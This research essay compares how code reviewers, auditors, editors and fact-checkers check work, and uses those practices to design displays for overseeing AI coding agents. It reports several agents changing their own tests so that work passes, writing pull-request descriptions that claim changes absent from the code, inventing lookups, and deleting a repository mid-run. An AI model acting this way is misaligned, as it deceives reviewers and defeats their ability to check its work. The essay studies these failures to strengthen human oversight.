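When none of this is enough, reviewers ask the author. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird found that the biggest difficulty for reviewers at Microsoft was understanding why the author had made a change. These reviewers talked to the author in person 20–40% of the time. Open-source reviewers mostly have to ask in writing. In the threads that Pascarella and colleagues analysed, the typical wait for a first reply was up to seven hours, depending on the kind of question, and about 18% of threads never received one.

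### How they read larger changes

In the sessions that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, reviewers mostly read changes of up to 176 lines from top to bottom. For larger changes, they began to choose their own order. Some reviewed the easy parts first so they could concentrate on the rest. Others started with the core of the change and followed the program's execution from there. Many divided the change into chunks, such as individual files, commits or functional areas. This made the work manageable, but they could lose sight of the overall picture, so in two reviews they finished by reading everything in order.

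Eye-tracking experiments, which record where on the screen people look, fit the findings for small changes. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report in their summary of these experiments that people mostly read from top to bottom in two stages, first scanning all the code quickly and then returning to particular segments. But the experiments usually use small, artificial changes, so they are weak evidence of how someone reads a pull request with 30 files. Reading order alone also isn't enough to guide the design of a display. A designer would want to know whether people who scan for longer find more defects, or whether a display that encouraged a longer scan would help people who scan only briefly.

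Some of the experts' shortcuts look risky. They considered tests easy to review because tests do not run in the live product. But in the invoice case, the altered test was the main clue that something was wrong, so a reviewer who skimmed the tests could easily have missed it. Two reviewers sometimes read the tests first because they show what the author intended, while another preferred to read them last. A single wrong line can also mishandle every refund, although another reviewer said that not many things can go wrong in one line of code.

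Reviewers also disagreed about how much to rely on earlier comments. Some read the discussion first to see what others had covered, and one of them might then decide that their own review was unnecessary. But reviewers worried that other people's comments could bias them, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest letting reviewers hide existing comments. A display that opens with someone else's verdict might bias its users in the same way.

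### Trust in the author

Reviewers ask who wrote a change partly to decide how much to check. One reviewer in the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues saw that the author had maintained a testing framework for several years, and concluded that the change would probably include tests. Another gave a small change final approval because they trusted its author and their own judgment.

At this company, reviewers vote from −2 to +2, and a change needs a total of at least +2 before anyone can merge it into the main version of the code. A +1 means the reviewer approves but wants someone else to look too. The researchers report that 26 of the 34 reviews ended in a positive vote, although their list of sessions contains only 25 positive votes (14 of +1 and 11 of +2). In 12 of those 25 reviews, the reviewer also left comments. Four reviews ended in −1, and nobody voted −2.

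When a reviewer approves a change but asks for corrections, the software provides some protection by blocking the merge until someone marks every comment as resolved. The change's author can do this, so the reviewer may never see the corrections. Reviewers said they trusted colleagues to deal with comments properly, and one called a second look "just a waste of time".

The votes alone do not prove that reviewers were too trusting, because nobody knows how many of these changes were faulty. In the reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, reviewers approved only five of 25 changes outright, requested corrections to 11 and commented on nine without giving a verdict. The totals are hard to compare because the two groups reviewed different changes, mostly with different review tools. What reviewers said about their decisions is better evidence of trust than how often they approved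 changes.

Some of this trust comes from earlier conversations. Five of the 10 reviewers in the second study stressed the value of agreeing on a solution with the author before the review, and one said that this left less to challenge. Reviewers may also trust the automatic tests. When a pull request was "really really big", one reviewer took passing tests as a sign that existing behaviour had not changed. Reviewers may therefore do the least reading on the largest changes, where the diff is hardest to follow.

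A reviewer who knows the author has information that isn't on the screen, such as the author's strengths, habits and current project. This information may be good evidence about the quality of the code, but the reviewer gets it from working with the author. Estes and colleagues note that these earlier studies assume a human author whose intentions reviewers can work out from the description and the discussion.

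### Do these questions find defects?

None of these five studies planted errors or counted the defects that reviewers missed, so they cannot show, for example, that reviewers who ask about rationale catch more of the defects than those who don't.

Bacchelli and Bird come closest to connecting reviewers' understanding of code with finding defects. They asked 873 programmers how much understanding each purpose of code review requires, and finding defects ranked highest. 82% also said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, and described it as deeper and more likely to uncover subtle defects. These are opinions about what helps, though, and knowing a file well may come from years of working on it, so a panel of background information might not have the same effect.

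Bacchelli and Bird also classified 570 review comments. Only 14% were about defects, mostly simple logic errors such as a wrong condition, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code. Yet 44% of the programmers had named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. They attribute the gap mainly to reviewers not understanding the changes well enough. This is plausible because a reviewer can spot untidy code without knowing what it is for. But untidy code may also be more common than faulty code, and programmers may have fixed many defects before the review.

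Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report session times that are just as hard to interpret. The 13 reviews that ended in approval without comments took less than six minutes on average, while the nine that ended in a neutral or negative vote took about 35. Reviewers may have found more problems because they spent longer looking, or finding a problem may have prolonged the review. The approved changes may also have been smaller.

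Other researchers have measured defects, but they have mostly related them to how people review rather than what they ask. For example, Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite experiments on focused reviews and on the order of files. Pascarella and colleagues cite a study of Qt in which files examined by more reviewers were less likely to have defects after release. An additional reviewer may ask a new question or just notice a different line.

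Even without such measurements, there is a good argument that reviewers need to know the rationale for a change. A reviewer who does not know what the code is supposed to do cannot reliably tell a defect from a deliberate choice. In the billing case, the diff shows that the function ignores refunds, but only the club's request shows that this is wrong. The argument also applies to consistency and risk, because a reviewer who sees only the changed lines cannot catch a fault that depends on code elsewhere. It is weaker for splitting a change or finding an expert, which may help people review but do not themselves show whether the code is correct.

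Reviewers may also ask some questions for reasons other than finding errors. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that they also review code to learn, share knowledge and keep the team informed. A reviewer who asks about an unfamiliar function may be asking so they can use it later.

Reviewers may also not ask for information that would help them. Researchers have used records of past bug fixes to predict where new faults will appear, but the engineers surveyed by Tao and colleagues rated this history among the least important information. Developers explained that they cared more about the current code and already knew which areas caused trouble. Someone new to the project would not know which areas those are, and a display based only on what experienced reviewers ask for would leave out the bug-fix history.

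## What do auditors, editors and fact-checkers look for?

Code reviewers usually know who wrote a change, and they often trust that person. Auditors check figures from managers who may gain from misstating them, and fact-checkers check claims from strangers. Editors mostly work with honest writers, but they have to find faults the writers missed. These three professions therefore have checks that code reviewers seldom use.

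### How an audit is organised

An audit is an independent examination of whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances. That question is too broad to answer directly, so auditors break the accounts into narrower claims called assertions. For example, a wholesaler may report that its customers owe it £2 million. That figure is right only if those customers exist and owe the money, the sales took place before the end of the year, the wholesaler still has the right to collect the debts, and the customers are likely to pay. Auditors also test completeness, the assertion that the accounts leave nothing out, which matters most for what the company owes.

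Different claims in the accounts need different checks. To test whether a recorded sale happened, an auditor can start with its entry and look for the delivery note. That would never reveal an unrecorded bill. To test whether the accounts are complete, the auditor might start with payments the company made just after the end of the year and check whether the accounts included those debts. A code reviewer who reads a diff also starts from what the author entered, so reading it does not test whether the author left out a necessary change.

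Auditors look for material errors rather than every error. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, or £50,000 for a wholesaler that makes £1 million. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. Code reviewers have no such threshold, and the number of changed lines would be a poor substitute.

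Auditing standards also rank evidence by its source. A customer's written confirmation of a debt, sent directly to the auditor, is generally more reliable than an invoice from the wholesaler's own files, which is more reliable than a manager's spoken assurance. Stock that the auditor has counted is better evidence than a report of someone else's count. The ranking has exceptions, because a customer may be part of a fraud, but the principle is to prefer evidence that the people under review could not easily have altered. Research on reasoning supports looking for a second source. *Deception in evidential reasoning* reports that people make substantial errors when they judge a single, possibly deceptive source, and that they reason better when independent reports confirm or contradict it.

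### How experts come to suspect fraud

Auditors can follow all these rules and still miss a fraud because they never suspect one. Paul Johnson, Stefano Grazioli, Karim Jamal and Glen Berryman asked 24 partners at international accounting firms to review four cases about real companies. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulations, and only a few consistently detected them.

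The researchers attribute auditors' success to interpreting inconsistencies in light of what managers want and what they could do to get it. Auditors rarely meet fraud at work, so they may have learned this from everyday experience of deception. Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, gives an example that would fit the wholesaler. A company sharply raises several customers' credit limits but sets aside no extra money for unpaid debts. This could be an oversight, but if the managers want to keep earnings rising, an auditor should consider whether they are increasing sales by selling to customers who may never pay, and hiding the cost.

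Johnson and his colleagues also built a computer model that used this strategy, and it detected the frauds. They then gave the model the errors that each auditor had made, and the altered versions matched 84 of the 96 judgments. The researchers had based the alterations on those same judgments, so the match is not an independent test of the model. Simon adds that most of the partners did not appear to use the strategy consistently and successfully, so it describes what a few experts did rather than normal professional practice.

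In *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, Grazioli (1998) used the same theory to find out where experts go wrong. He asked 18 loan officers, who averaged 15 years in the financial industry, to think aloud while rating a company that wanted to borrow $5 million. Each officer rated one of three companies, all of which had made themselves look more profitable than they were, for example by overstating the price of their stock or inventing assets.

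Only four of the 18 officers recognised that the application was misleading. Six considered the company a viable borrower, and eight thought it had ordinary business problems. If one of those eight gave the company a low credit rating, the rating could be mistaken for a sign that the officer had detected the deception. Grazioli compared the officers' reasoning with a model of successful detection and counted the errors at each step.

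| Step | Error | Errors per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an anomaly | Missing or dismissing a manipulated figure | 24 of 48 |
| Consider manipulation | Accepting the figure or blaming business conditions | 15 of 24 |
| Test the explanation | Failing to confirm a correct suspicion | 0 of 24 |
| Reach a verdict | Ignoring an earlier hypothesis in the final rating | 8 of 24 |

Officers who failed to detect the deception made an average of 0.91 errors per opportunity to consider manipulation, compared with 0.18 for those who succeeded. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, because an officer must consider manipulation before concluding that figures are false. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they missed the manipulated figures. This result is more informative, but only four officers succeeded, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real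 difference.

Grazioli suggested that the bank's software highlight figures that are both unusual for the company's history or industry and likely to help managers get the loan. He also suggested that it list deception as a possible explanation. The officers' existing software did neither. But his study and the one with audit partners used only dishonest companies, so neither provides a false alarm rate.

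*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* describes an experiment in which, according to the Illinois News Bureau, 31 very experienced auditors each judged four companies from chief executives' answers to financial analysts, background information and financial statements. Software drew the excerpts of these answers from five companies that had committed fraud and five that had not. The auditors were less accurate about the fraudulent companies than about the honest ones, unless the researchers had told them that signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying something that conflicts with what one believes, can help reveal deception.

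Auditors given the instruction also identified more accurately which sentences related to the fraud. The instruction may have made them more suspicious, but suspicion alone would not explain this improvement.

A specific warning seems to help more than a general one. EmoryBusiness' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes a study in which auditors mostly responded to a higher risk of fraud by taking larger samples, which was no more effective at uncovering it. Few chose checks that targeted the particular risk. In an experiment, Simon prompted auditors to connect warning signs with managers' goals. They identified more of the risks relevant to the actual fraud without listing more risks overall, and auditors who identified more relevant risks proposed more checks that would target the fraud. Asking them to write down their own expectations first did not add to the benefit.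 The experiment measured auditors' plans rather than frauds caught, but it suggests that a line explaining what might have gone wrong and how to check it would be more useful on an oversight display than "high risk".

Auditors face some obstacles that a better display would not solve. In *Investigating the black box of external audit practice*, Kassem (2023) interviewed 24 experienced auditors at the four largest accounting firms. They described clients who pressured and intimidated auditors when they raised concerns about fraud, and dishonest partners within the firms.

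### How editors find and repair faults

In the 1980s, John Hayes, Linda Flower, Karen Schriver and colleagues distinguished between detecting a problem in a text and diagnosing it. An editor who finds a paragraph confusing has detected a problem. Diagnosing it means identifying the cause, such as a technical term used before it is defined, which also suggests how to fix it. Editors can skip diagnosis and rewrite the paragraph, which is sometimes quicker. Someone reviewing an agent's work can also reject it without diagnosing the problem, but needs a diagnosis to give the agent useful instructions.

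Bisaillon (2007), in *Professional Editing Strategies Used by Six Editors*, filmed editors at work and found that they detected problems by anticipating errors and by comparing the text with what they knew. That knowledge could be certain, uncertain or absent. Suppose a travel guide gives the height of Ben Nevis as 1,245 metres. An editor who is certain that the mountain is 1,345 metres high corrects the number, and one who is unsure looks it up. An editor who has no idea of the height will notice nothing odd, and will catch the error only by checking every number. A display based on what experts find suspicious would not help that third editor, but one that marked every factual claim without a source might.

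ULaval Nouvelles' *Le poids des mots* describes how Bisaillon filmed each editor for two hours and then asked how they had solved the problems. The editors solved more than half of the problems automatically, and dealt with the others immediately or came back to them later. Interviews alone might have missed the automatic corrections. Editors with many years of experience thought more about the intended reader and were more willing to rewrite. But each editor worked on a different document, from a ministerial report to a magazine article, so the study cannot show whose approach caught more faults.

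Editors commonly read a text several times, first for structure, then for sentences, and finally for spelling and punctuation. They do this partly to avoid correcting commas in a chapter that may be cut, and partly because someone following an argument tends to overlook missing words. A code reviewer could similarly check first whether a change does what the request asked, then read all the altered tests together, and only then look at individual lines. Most review tools instead present the diff file by file.

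Writers find their own text especially hard to check because they know what they meant. If an explanation leaves out a step, the writer fills it in from memory without noticing, while a new reader gets stuck. Good writers learn to recognise when they need help. *Professional Writers and Revision* describes a strong introvert who would not normally consult anyone but asked for advice when a writing task became difficult. A code reviewer who has already agreed on a solution with the author may have the same trouble, because the reviewer also knows what the code is supposed to do and may read that into it.

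### How fact-checkers judge a source

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared the main American professional body for paediatricians with a small group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians relied on superficial features such as fonts and footnotes, and some wrongly judged the breakaway group more reputable.

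The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on a page and studying its contents. The fact-checkers read laterally, skimming the page and then opening other websites in new tabs to find out who was behind it and what others had written about it. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* also describes their "click restraint", or care in choosing which search results to open. Digital Promise reports that the fact-checkers spent longer than the other groups sorting through the results and were the most accurate.

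Readers who open another tab also need to search well. Some historians and students also read laterally but searched badly. For example, some looked for an exact phrase without putting it in quotation marks (Stanford News, 2017). A link on an oversight display to further evidence may likewise not help a reviewer who does not know what to look for.

The historians' mistakes are surprising because evaluating sources is a large part of their job. MiddleWeb suggests that safeguards in academic publishing make footnotes a fairly good sign of quality, whereas anyone can add footnotes to a website. The task was also close to the fact-checkers' daily work, which gave them an advantage. In *Internet or Archive*, McGrew later gave similar groups a contested historical question and identified successful approaches among both fact-checkers and historians. Lateral reading is therefore best seen as a good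 method for unfamiliar websites. Researchers have separately tested whether students benefit from learning it.

### What fact-checkers want from AI tools

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed 10 fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. They asked each participant to describe a claim they had recently checked, so some of the answers are about real cases, as in the critical decision method. Other answers are about AI tools that participants would like to have.

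The participants wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official records or the original video. One would get migration statistics from the migration authorities, not from a newspaper quoting them. Another would also check a dataset's method, whether it covered the right period and whether anyone had modified it. Existing automated fact-checking systems rely heavily on news articles and Wikipedia, so even their correct verdicts may rest on evidence that a fact-checker would not use.

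Nine of the 10 also raised *replicability*. They publish enough detail for readers to repeat their work, down to the database and page, and three avoided paid tools partly because readers might not have access to them. They expected similar detail from AI. One wanted to know, for example, that a tool had searched a person's posts from the past 12 months and which keywords it had used to narrow them down. A 20-page academic paper about the deep learning behind one tool had not helped her. Another wanted timestamps showing where a video appeared to be manipulated, so that she could check for herself and show her readers.

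Confidence scores were less popular. One participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for it, such as that a report's author had often had papers retracted. But a participant who was about half sure that some material was AI-generated felt more confident when a tool's score supported him, though that does not mean his judgment had become more accurate.

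Participants also needed to know what evidence was missing. When they couldn't settle a claim from available sources, they contacted officials or academics, so Warren and colleagues recommend that a tool identify the gap instead of just returning a verdict. One fact-checker thought a lack of evidence was worth publishing because it shows readers that no good data supports a common belief. Seven participants wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data. This was a practical concern for those working in Africa, since many tools handled local accents badly.

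The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation had to match how the tool really worked. Three would accept one that didn't, provided it was easy to understand and pass on to readers. Another worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Fact-checkers' own articles also leave out false starts and present the research as a neat sequence. Leaving them out is reasonable when readers can repeat each step, but an AI tool could produce an equally neat account of steps it never took.

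These requirements apply only to some tasks. Most participants did not care how a tool found claims worth checking, because a poor suggestion did little harm and they could compare several tools. They wanted much more explanation when a tool helped decide whether a claim was true.

The interviews show what fact-checkers ask for, but Warren and colleagues did not measure whether meeting those requests would help fact-checkers catch more false claims. Several participants also struggled to explain how they reached a verdict, and one called it instinct, so the list probably leaves out some of what they use. In the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the 208 non-experts also relied on evidence and tried to judge its sources even when the researchers had hidden who those sources were.

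### Comparing the professions

The table compares what each profession looks for when it checks work.

| Need | Code reviewers | Auditors | Editors | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard the work must meet | The purpose of the change and the project's conventions | Accounting rules, up to a materiality threshold | The intended reader's needs and correct language | Agreement between the claim and the best evidence |
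| Origin of the evidence | The diff, the tests and the author's explanation | Outside evidence ranks above company records | The text and the editor's own knowledge | Primary sources, and who is behind them |
| Independent confirmation | Automatic tests, and sometimes running the code | Replies from customers and the auditor's own counts | Looking up uncertain facts | Other websites, outside experts and colleagues |
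| What is missing | Other code that needs the same change | Unrecorded debts and costs | Steps the reader could not fill in | Evidence needed for a verdict |
| The author's incentives | Rarely considered | What managers gain from a false figure | Rarely relevant, as writers usually want faults found | Who runs or funds the source |

Code reviewers already look beyond the diff, but much of what they find, such as the pull request's description, also comes from the author. Auditors and fact-checkers would want to know who produced each piece of evidence and whether the author could have shaped it. In the invoice case, they would have distrusted the passing tests once they saw that the agent had edited one. They would also ask what the author might gain from approval. This question adds more to code review, because none of the seven information needs that Pascarella and colleagues identified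 covers incentives.

The professions differ most in how they treat the author's explanation. Code reviewers treat the author as the best source on why a change exists. Auditors also question managers, but they treat the answers as claims to test. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether AI models can distinguish managers' explanations of a company's results from the real causes. Each approach suits a different question. The author may be the only one who knows what a change was meant to do, but a reviewer can check independently whether it works.

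Fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page quickly to find out whether its source can be trusted, while editors read closely because a trustworthy writer can still make mistakes. A reliable author can also submit an incorrect code change, so lateral reading can supplement a close reading of the diff but cannot replace it.

Editors often fix the faults they find, but independence rules generally prevent auditors from preparing the accounts they audit, since they would then be checking their own work. A reviewer who rewrites part of an agent's code has the same problem and may need someone else to review that part.

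Even the main auditing standards on fraud do not explain how to evaluate managers' motives, according to Kassem's *Beyond the Numbers*. A designer who wants to include a check on incentives in an oversight display would therefore have to work out the questions from studies of successful auditors, and few of those auditors have been observed catching a fraud.

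## Which of these needs can an AI agent's record meet?

When a diff doesn't show why a colleague made a change, a reviewer can ask the colleague. An agent's answer would be newly generated text, which may not match what happened during the run. But an agent leaves a far more detailed record than most human programmers do. In November 2026, Estes and colleagues mapped reviewers' needs to this record to see which needs it could meet.

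The mapping covers 11 needs. Seven come from the study of open-source review threads. Four more were added because at least two studies mentioned each one and at least one described it as something reviewers look for or act on. All 11 were then matched against six earlier studies, three from before AI agents and three about AI-written code. The mapping is therefore a synthesis of published work, not a new cognitive task analysis, and it has not yet been tested on reviewers.

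### Four needs that agents make pressing

*Verification evidence* shows how the author checked the change. Reviewers want this from human authors too, but agents often write or alter the tests themselves, and code that passes them can still be wrong. Estes and colleagues add that unsuccessful pull requests from agents fail the project's automatic checks more often.

*Impact and completeness* covers whether a change breaks code elsewhere and whether it does everything the request asked. It is the only one of the four needs that Estes and colleagues do not list as harder to meet when the author is an agent. Microsoft's developers already found it hard to meet with human authors. It still deserves attention because an agent can run out of time or steps before starting part of the request.

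*Description–code consistency* is whether a pull request's description matches the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their software scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. It flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as poor matches.

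Two researchers then classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. Of these, 45.4% claimed a change that the code did not contain (a "phantom change"), and another 22% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% figure is uncertain. In a sample of 600 that the researchers labelled by hand, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its warnings were wrong. The score may also miss a description that names the right files but misstates what the code does. That could partly explain why Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in a far larger share of agents' work reports.

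For the four agents other than GitHub Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, so they merged most of these agents' badly described changes. With Copilot included, the rates were 28.3% and 80%. That larger gap is weak evidence that reviewers usually notice the mismatch, because 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted just 3.4% of those. Some of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

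*Provenance* means which agent and model did the work, and what prompt they received. It is the only added need with no counterpart in the older studies. A reviewer who knows a human author can consider that person's track record, and an agent's name might be useful in the same way. Gong and colleagues flagged 8.7% of Copilot's descriptions but only 0.4% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The prompt is useful because it shows the reviewer what the user asked for.

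Two of the original seven needs also become more important, namely knowing whether a change is necessary and whether to split it. Reviewers often reject agents' pull requests because nobody wanted the change or because it is too large.

### Rules for extracting the evidence

Few reviewers could read an agent's whole record. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs of three coding agents. Runs of one agent, OpenHands, averaged 29 rounds and about 1.2 million tokens. Bouzenia and Pradel divided each round into a thought, an action and a result, and sorted the actions into categories such as exploring files, reproducing a fault and running tests.

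Estes and colleagues base their extraction rules on these categories. A program would number and classify each step, note which tests failed, and then apply a rule for each need. Another program would confirm that every step cited in the summary exists and contains the quoted text. This check would prevent invented quotations, but it would not show that a conclusion drawn from a step is correct.

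For rationale and correct understanding, the program extracts what the agent wrote before each edit it kept. For code context, the program lists files the agent read but did not change, and search results the agent never opened. In the invoice case, an unopened result might be a second copy of the date-reading function.

The rule for alternative solutions finds edits that the agent discarded or reversed, and the checks that followed them. This can save a reviewer from suggesting something that has already failed. The rule can't find solutions the agent never tried, which are often the ones a reviewer would suggest.

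To judge whether a change was necessary, the program checks the agent's record for a failure before the first edit. For example, if the agent fed in an American invoice and saw the wrong date before changing any code, the reviewer has evidence that the fault was real. This check works better for repairs than for new features, which may have no existing failure to reproduce.

The splitting rule groups edits by the smaller goal they served. A group with its own cycle of reproducing, editing and checking could perhaps be a separate pull request. The program also lists files that served none of these goals, such as leftover notes and scripts.

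The rule for verification is the most detailed. The program lists every check the agent ran after its last edit, with what each check tested, who wrote it and the result. It separates the project's own tests from scripts the agent wrote, and reports whether the agent changed a check between runs. For the invoice fix, the reviewer would see that all 48 tests passed and that the agent had changed one of them.

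For impact, the program reports whether the agent searched for other uses of each named piece of code it edited, such as a function, how many of the results it opened, and whether any check ran the code that depends on the edited piece. For completeness, it lists the parts of the request that the agent never acted on, much as an auditor searches for unrecorded debts. It also notes whether the run hit a limit.

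The program compares the description with the code by checking the agent's closing message against recorded events. Fixed rules can test a claim like "tests pass" against the test runs, or "focused fix" against the list of changed files, but they cannot handle most ordinary sentences. Estes and colleagues suggest that a small AI model could pick out further claims, though it might misread them.

Provenance comes directly from the run's metadata. There is no rule for specialised expertise, because the record doesn't show which colleague understands the billing system.

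Estes and colleagues rate a need as directly answered if the record contains the information itself, and partly answered if it contains signals that a reviewer must interpret. They rate only provenance as directly answered, specialised expertise as not answered, and the rest as partly answered. The evidence behind a "partly answered" rating varies widely, from a saved test result to an unopened search result that may not matter. Even a direct answer may not help much with the decision, since knowing which model wrote the code does not show whether it works.

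### An example pull request

Estes and colleagues illustrate the method with an OpenHands run on a problem from ec2-metadata. This Python library lets a program on Amazon's cloud look up facts about the machine it runs on, including an identifier for the machine's location. According to the release notes in Safety CLI's *ec2 metadata*, the project's own fix made the library return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when Amazon's service gives a "not found" error for that identifier.

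The researchers selected events from the agent's run and turned them into a proposed comment on the pull request, with bracketed numbers that point to the original messages.

For a change like this, the necessity rule would check whether a "not found" response made the old code fail before the first edit. The verification rule would check whether the same response appeared again after the last edit, and who wrote the test. A test outside Amazon's cloud has to imitate the service, so passing it would show only that the code handles the imitation.

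The impact rule would check whether the agent had searched for code that uses the identifier, because code that expects text may break when it receives `None`. But ec2-metadata is a library, so much of that code is in other people's programs, which the agent's searches would not reach. The record also cannot show whether returning `None` is better than reporting an error, which is for the maintainers to decide.

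Designers can try the rules on plenty of other cases. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* describes a public set of 67,074 OpenHands runs on issues from 1,823 Python projects.

### What the agent claims and what the tools show

A summary should label the agent's explanations separately from observed results, because the explanations can be wrong. In Bouzenia and Pradel's data, agents sometimes misread a result, for example by treating a failed test as proof that they had fixed the bug. For two of the three agents, such misreadings occurred in about 3% of the cases where a thought followed a result.

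Misreadings were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Actions that did not match the agent's preceding thought were a better sign of failure. In OpenHands, they made up 3.5% of actions in failed runs and 1% in successful ones. It might therefore help if a display flagged these mismatches, such as when an agent writes that it will run one test and then runs another. But the study included only about 10 successful runs per agent, and the agents were much older than today's.

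An agent's unproven claim can still help a reviewer decide where to look. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. Developers can give cattrs their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote that the new feature would still use them. An AI reviewer tested this with a function that always produced 999. The new feature produced 1, so it had ignored the function. The fault was in the diff, but the agent's statement gave the reviewer a specific behaviour to test.

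Tool outputs need careful reading too, because a recorded pass shows only that certain checks succeeded on one version of the code. Luo and colleagues also describe a change to FastAPI, a tool for building web services. One setting could be on, off or unspecified, and when unspecified it was supposed to take the value set for the group around it. After a repair, all 11 tests the agent had chosen passed. An AI reviewer then put one group inside another and found that the code had turned "unspecified" into "off", so the outer group's "on" no longer had any effect.

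The same problem affects SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software issues. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that it runs only the test files that changed with the original human fix. Those tests may not cover everything an agent's fix affects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes made by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers may reject working code, for instance if it is hard to maintain, so this figure is not an error rate. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback.

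The timing of a check matters too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents followed only 6.2–13.6% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before editing again or finishing. An agent that edits in ten turns and then tests once would score 10%, so these low figures don't mean that most runs ended unchecked. But some runs will have no check after the last edit, and the display should show this plainly.

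A verification rule that looks only for edits may miss other changes to the product. In one of these runs, an agent checked its work and then deleted the code repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script that the finished system needed. The agent rebuilt the repository but still failed the task. The rule should treat earlier checks as out of date after any command that could change the product, including a deletion.

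### Evidence that the agents did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems, mostly on question-answering tasks (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In 68 of those runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared.

The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, they received it but never mentioned it, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms it was looking for. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

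These results are a good reason to show reviewers where the agent's claims contradict its tool results. A display of only the last few steps would often leave out the cause, because the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. About a quarter of the errors began with something an agent had made up, such as a lookup it never performed. Even when nothing in the record contradicts such a claim, a display could show that no step supports it.

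But all 95 runs had failed, so the study cannot show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions. If they often do, flagging every contradiction would cause many false alarms. Warning signs may also be easier to recognise in a run already known to have failed. An AI model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators.

The researchers also noticed that in 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A provenance line could easily misattribute such an answer, so a display should identify the program that produced the final output as well as the model.

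### Early results with AI reviewers

Luo and colleagues tested whether the record helps AI models review code. They collected 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks and compared each with a reference solution to produce a list of 882 problems. They measured what share of these problems the AI reviewers found. The last column covers the 51 problems that directly explained why a solution failed its task.

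| What the AI reviewer received | All problems found | Problems that caused failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Diff and code only | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full record as well | 25.9% | Not reported |
| Only the user's and agent's messages from the record | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| A map of questions linked to evidence in the record | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The map separated observations from interpretations, much as Estes and colleagues propose, and attached a suggested check to each priority question. The map's advantage over the full record suggests that selection matters. Reviewers given the full record opened only about 10% of its text.

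The comparison favours the record in two ways, though. The record included the task description, which reviewers with only the diff did not receive, so some of the gain may come from knowing what the user had asked for. The map also led reviewers to do more work, and they used about three to six times as much input text as reviewers with only the diff. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were false alarms.

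Messages alone did almost as well as the map overall, even though they left out all tool results. This comparison therefore only weakly supports putting tool results at the centre of a display. The map's clearest advantage was on the problems that caused failure, but there were only 51.

Zhang and colleagues found that the record of an agent's steps, its trajectory, did not always help. They had a separate AI critic review agents' work and return its findings so the agents could correct their work. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the critic's feedback raised accuracy by 8.4–9.5 percentage points when it saw the trajectory and by 5.9–6.9 when it saw only the task and the changes. On SWE-bench tasks, the gains were 3.9–6.1 points with the trajectory and 5.1–6.6 without it. Critics without the trajectory also did better on visual tasks such as building a playable game.

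None of this shows what human reviewers would do. Estes and colleagues plan to test this by giving people the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted evidence, and mainly measuring how often they approve incorrect changes.

### A draft display specification

The table below turns the mapping into a draft specification for a display beside the diff. It splits impact and completeness into two rows and adds needs from auditing and editing, which Estes and colleagues do not cover.

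| Need | Item shown | Source in the record | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The user's request, then the agent's reason for each kept edit, labelled as its explanation | First user message and text before each edit | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Correct understanding | The agent's account of what each edit does, with the same label | Text before each edit | Whether the code does that |
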